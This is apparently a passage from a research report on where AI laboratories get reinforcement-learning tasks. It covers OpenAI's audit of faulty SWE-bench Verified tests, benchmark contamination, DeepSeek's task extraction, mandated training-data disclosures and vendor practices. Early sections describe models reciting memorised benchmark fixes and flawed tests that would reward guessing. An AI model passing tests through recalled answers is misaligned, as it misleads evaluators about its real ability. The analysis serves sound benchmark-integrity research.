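The best evidence of how much public code the leading models have seen comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. Laboratories then used it widely to compare their models. Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures.

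OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent).

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, requires adding support for type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't named in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different function name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the programmer's original change fixed three, and the tests check all of them. The remaining seven had other faults.

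These faults matter for training as well as for measurement. If a laboratory used the Pylint problem for RL, the training would reward models for guessing a name. If the 138 problems were the only ones o3 struggled with, the benchmark contained at most 56 problems that were both sound and hard enough for o3 to learn from. That small number supports the argument about difficulty, at least for a famous set that is more than a year old.

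OpenAI also tested whether models had seen the answers. It gave GPT-5 each problem's description, identification number, human-written fix and tests. GPT-5 prompted three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per problem, adapting its approach to their replies. A separate judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the problem. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI staff read the examples the company published.

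All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini received only the ID number of a problem from Django, a framework for building websites, and reproduced details of both the description and the fix. GPT-5.2 received an excerpt from a description saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess from this that the fix stops early if there is no username. But GPT-5.2 also reproduced the detail that the fix stops early when the password is missing, which was not in the excerpt.

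The Claude example is weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed. Claude could have learned them from an older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

The audit shows exposure to the benchmark, but not that any laboratory deliberately used it for RL. OpenAI points out that many laboratories train on the repositories the problems come from, and a model that learns to predict the text of a repository and its release notes can memorise a fix. RL doesn't require memorising the fix, because a solution can pass the tests without resembling the programmer's. Exact recall of somebody else's wording is therefore what one would expect from pre-training. A laboratory could also have used the benchmark for RL, but the audit wasn't designed to detect that.

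OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the audit doesn't show how many of the 500 problems each model could recite. The audit also left out reasoning models, which may recall more or less than the ones it tested. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix there.

Ofir Press (2026), one of the researchers who created SWE-bench, rejects the argument that benchmarks made from public data are invalid because models have trained on the answers. He argues that models can't be reciting the answers, because they score close to zero when such a benchmark first appears, even though the answers are already public. He treats post-training on the answers as a separate matter and calls it cheating.

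His point is a good argument against the claim that public benchmarks measure only memory. The fixes in SWE-bench were on the internet before the benchmark existed, and the first models to attempt it failed nearly every problem. But those early failures don't show that memory doesn't help later models. A weak model that has seen a fix may be unable to find the right file or edit it correctly. Once a model can do both, remembering one parameter's name may be enough to turn a failure into a pass.

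In one example from OpenAI, a Django problem can only be solved by adding a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2 per cent of the benchmark. The best score had risen by about that much in six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that memory can matter when leading models are only a few points apart. Press could still be right that most of the improvement since 2023 reflects skill.

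The audit is good evidence that public code, including the fixes, has gone into the pre-training of all three companies' models, which makes tasks built from that code less useful for RL. But OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends that other laboratories do the same. A laboratory that no longer uses a benchmark to advertise its models has less reason to keep it out of their training.

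### Tasks used for open-weight models

Companies that publish their models' weights often describe the training in more detail. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. That is more than twice the number in Toloka's whole text and software catalogue, and slightly more than the 21,336 in the first version of SWE-rebench.

DeepSeek extracted its 24,667 tasks from public code and fixes rather than downloading a finished set. All of them count as public if the word means that anyone could obtain the raw material, but the figure doesn't show that any were available to download ready to use. The example is therefore strong evidence that public code still matters for RL, but weak evidence that public task sets do.

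DeepSeek's example also shows that a laboratory can avoid buying ordinary coding tasks. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, its 24,667 tasks would have cost about $5 million to $49 million from a vendor. DeepSeek still had to pay for engineers and computing, but SWE-smith's cost of five cents a task shows that automated production can be cheap when the quality requirements are modest.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not work the same way, because they have far more money for purchases and their strongest models solve more of the tasks that automated methods produce, leaving fewer worth training on. Technical reports may also omit what a laboratory bought from vendors, even when they describe its own method in detail. Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge had sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, both of which publish model weights.

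A company that publishes a model's weights may still disclose little about its training data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by academic researchers, assigns grades from A+ to F to the training-data summaries that European law requires. The researchers gave the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for transparency, below the C+ they gave OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models got a B. The highest grades went mostly to small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which differ even more from the leading laboratories in size and budget. The grades cover all kinds of training data, so a good grade doesn't mean that a developer has listed its RL tasks.

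### What the laboratories disclose by law

California and the European Union now require AI companies to describe their training data, but these descriptions may not show how much of it is public. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), companies must publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 items, including whether they bought or licensed any of the datasets, the number of data points, who owns the data and whether it includes copyrighted material.

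OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only a few paragraphs long. It lists public data, "data that we partner with third parties to access", and information that users and "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. The summary doesn't use the words "purchased" or "licensed". Tasks that a laboratory buys from Mercor could count as data from partners or from human trainers.

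Other companies say more plainly that they buy data. Meta states that "some datasets are purchased or licensed from third parties", including commercial datasets and content from partners. Anthropic tells users in a notice about model training that it uses third-party datasets that are purchased, openly available, or obtained through agreements. Its California statement is longer than OpenAI's, but Goodwin found that neither company identified any specific dataset.

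The law gives them little reason to disclose more. It doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be, and LawAI, a research institute, points out that it has no enforcement provision of its own. xAI still sued to overturn the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, according to a separate alert from Goodwin (2026). xAI argues that information about its datasets is a trade secret and that forcing it to publish that information takes its property without compensation.

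The European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including post-training, so RL tasks are within its scope. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries in the required form, according to Tech Policy Press. All three have since done so. The European Union began enforcing the rule in August.

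The table compares five summaries, all from 2026: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* for the Gemini 3 Pro family, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Muse Spark, and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*. The summary from SpacexAI, formerly xAI, also covers Grok 4.6.

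| Laboratory | Public datasets | Private data from third parties | Data made for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Common Crawl, a large copy of the web; others described only in general terms | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains" | "OpenAI and our vendors create data", with help from experienced professionals |
| Anthropic | Common Crawl and unnamed "specialized datasets" from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face | Yes, both licensed and other private data | Prompts and preference data used in RL; no mention of vendors |
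| Google | None named | Educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics | Datasets from its business operations or its workforce |
| Meta | None named | Yes, both licensed and other private data | Data "curated and enriched by external vendor networks" and staff |
| SpacexAI | None named | Yes, including "custom datasets developed for AI-training purposes" | Data from third parties, employees and tutors |

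These statements confirm part of the reporting on vendors. OpenAI says it worked with professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work", which closely matches the expert tasks that vendors sell. The statements also mention custom datasets developed for AI training, which match the vendors' products equally well. A company risks a fine for an inaccurate summary, so these statements are better evidence that laboratories buy such data than an anonymous source would be.

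But the summaries don't show what share of training tasks is public. The European Commission asks for the total amount of each kind of data, such as text or images, in very broad ranges, and not for the exact mix of sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all report more than ten trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads. If each task took 2,000 tokens, Prime Intellect's 365,000 tasks would come to 0.73 billion tokens. That is less than 0.01 per cent of ten trillion, so a laboratory could use all of them without visibly changing its reported total.

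For the same reason, a laboratory could train on a public task set without having to name it. Companies must list "large" public datasets, but even a task set that matters a great deal for RL is tiny compared with a copy of the web. They must name private datasets only if the public already knows about them, so they needn't name purchased environments either.

Another problem is that companies put similar data under different headings. OpenAI reports its vendors' work under "other sources". Meta mentions its vendors under private data from third parties and says that it has no other sources. SpacexAI mentions data that third parties develop for training under both headings. These summaries also don't show how a laboratory would classify coding tasks that a vendor builds from a public repository and sells privately.

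An omission isn't reliable evidence either. Anthropic doesn't mention vendors in its European summary for Claude Opus 5, but it wrote in an earlier system card that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors", as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Wording also changes between versions of the same document. In July 2026, xAI (2026) described its private third-party data only as text, images, audio and video from many fields. It added the reference to custom datasets in August, along with Grok 4.6. xAI may have bought something new or just written a fuller description.

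Anthropic's mention of "specialized datasets" on GitHub and Hugging Face is the closest thing to an admission that a leading laboratory uses public task sets. Both sites host many such sets, but they also host other data, such as mathematical text and captioned images, so the mention doesn't prove that Anthropic uses task sets.

The share of public tasks in closed models' training therefore remains unknown. It is probably small in office, legal and medical work, where few public tasks exist. In coding, public repositories supply much of the material, but how much of it reaches the models as ready-made public task sets is also unknown.

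### Influence on what vendors build

The influence of public sets on private ones is easier to see, because several vendors advertise tasks for sale in the format of a named benchmark. The influence also shows in the trade's vocabulary. A founder who described early coding environments to Barber and Denain used the terms FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS, which are SWE-bench Verified's labels for tests that should start passing after a fix and tests that should keep passing.

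Vendors that adopt the format can also inherit its faults. Tests from a programmer's original change may require a function name that the task description never mentions, or check for bugs that it leaves out. Keeping a task private doesn't correct this. OpenAI found such faults in a benchmark even though three engineers had already checked each problem. The audit deliberately covered problems that models struggled with, so its 59.4 per cent fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But laboratories also want tasks that their models struggle with, and a vendor that selects for difficulty will collect faulty tasks along with hard ones. Turing adds the names of required functions to its tasks, which addresses the fault in the Pylint problem.

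Public sets may have less influence on which subjects vendors cover, because a benchmark can make a field easier to quantify but can't create much commercial value where there was none. Laboratories would want coding tasks even if SWE-bench had never existed, because programmers are expensive and a computer can check much of their work. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories care most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected enterprise workflows such as filing expense reports and updating customer records to grow rapidly as a result.

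Vendors are also moving beyond what most benchmarks test. According to Barber and Denain, benchmarks typically give a model one instruction and score the result, but interest is growing in environments where an agent and a user exchange several messages. Interviewees also mentioned environments with more than one goal, and tools that let researchers inspect and change a model's attempt. Vendors have fewer public examples to imitate for tasks like these.

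OpenAI says that experts privately write the tasks in its GDPval benchmark, and it describes some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. It may have built the benchmark first and then bought training data to match, or it may have built both because it wanted a model that could do office work. Either way, public task sets still matter, because they have strongly shaped the form of private coding tasks and vendors still use public scores to sell their data.

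### Fields without a vendor

A vendor needs a customer who will pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a task, so some fields will have few private tasks or none. These may include small languages with too few paying users and narrow branches of science with too few people working in them. A public set could provide tasks for such a field if someone else paid to have them written.

xAI has used a public dataset in a field where broad coverage is hard to buy. In its summary for Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, xAI (2026) lists FLEURS among the public datasets it used for training. FLEURS is a speech version of FLoRes, a translation benchmark, with 2,009 sentences in 102 languages. The sentences come from the parts of FLoRes that its makers published for development and testing. xAI thus acknowledges that it trained a commercial model on material from a public benchmark.

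FLEURS is a limited example because it is a collection of recordings and sentences rather than a set of RL tasks with graders, and because vendors do sell speech in some of its 102 languages. It still shows that a company with a large budget will use free data that covers something the company wants. Recording about 2,000 sentences in each of 102 languages would mean paying for more than 200,000 recordings, and many of those languages have few customers.

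AI research tasks are a different kind of gap, because secrecy makes laboratories reluctant to order them from a vendor. Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect's bounties for public environments include one based on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A laboratory can use such an environment without telling anyone what it wants. It may still prefer its own tasks, since its staff know the subject better than most outsiders.

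At the usual prices, a public set of 1,000 tasks for a neglected field would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, which a foundation or government could pay. But if Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task is right, a laboratory would still need about $2.4 million of computing to train on the set. Getting the tasks free would save it between 8 and 45 per cent of the combined cost of tasks and computing. That saving is useful, but too small to make a laboratory train on tasks that are badly written or teach skills it doesn't want.

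The makers of such a set would therefore have to meet the same standards as a vendor, and would preferably use a format that laboratories already run. A vendor can improve its tasks because its customer reports pass rates and faulty graders, whereas the makers of a public set may never learn which laboratories have tried it or why they stopped.

Publishing a task set also shortens its useful life, because later models may learn the published answers in pre-training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and with canary strings, unusual character sequences that let a laboratory find and remove the text from its training data. The makers of a training set could protect their reference solutions the same way and still publish the instructions and graders. They could also keep some tasks private to measure whether training on the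 public ones had taught a model anything beyond the answers.

A public set could still be the main source of tasks for a field that vendors ignore, and the xAI example makes this plausible. But the five laboratories' summaries for their main models include no such case. A laboratory may also have decided that a field with no vendor isn't worth its own computing, in which case it wouldn't use a free set, no matter how good.
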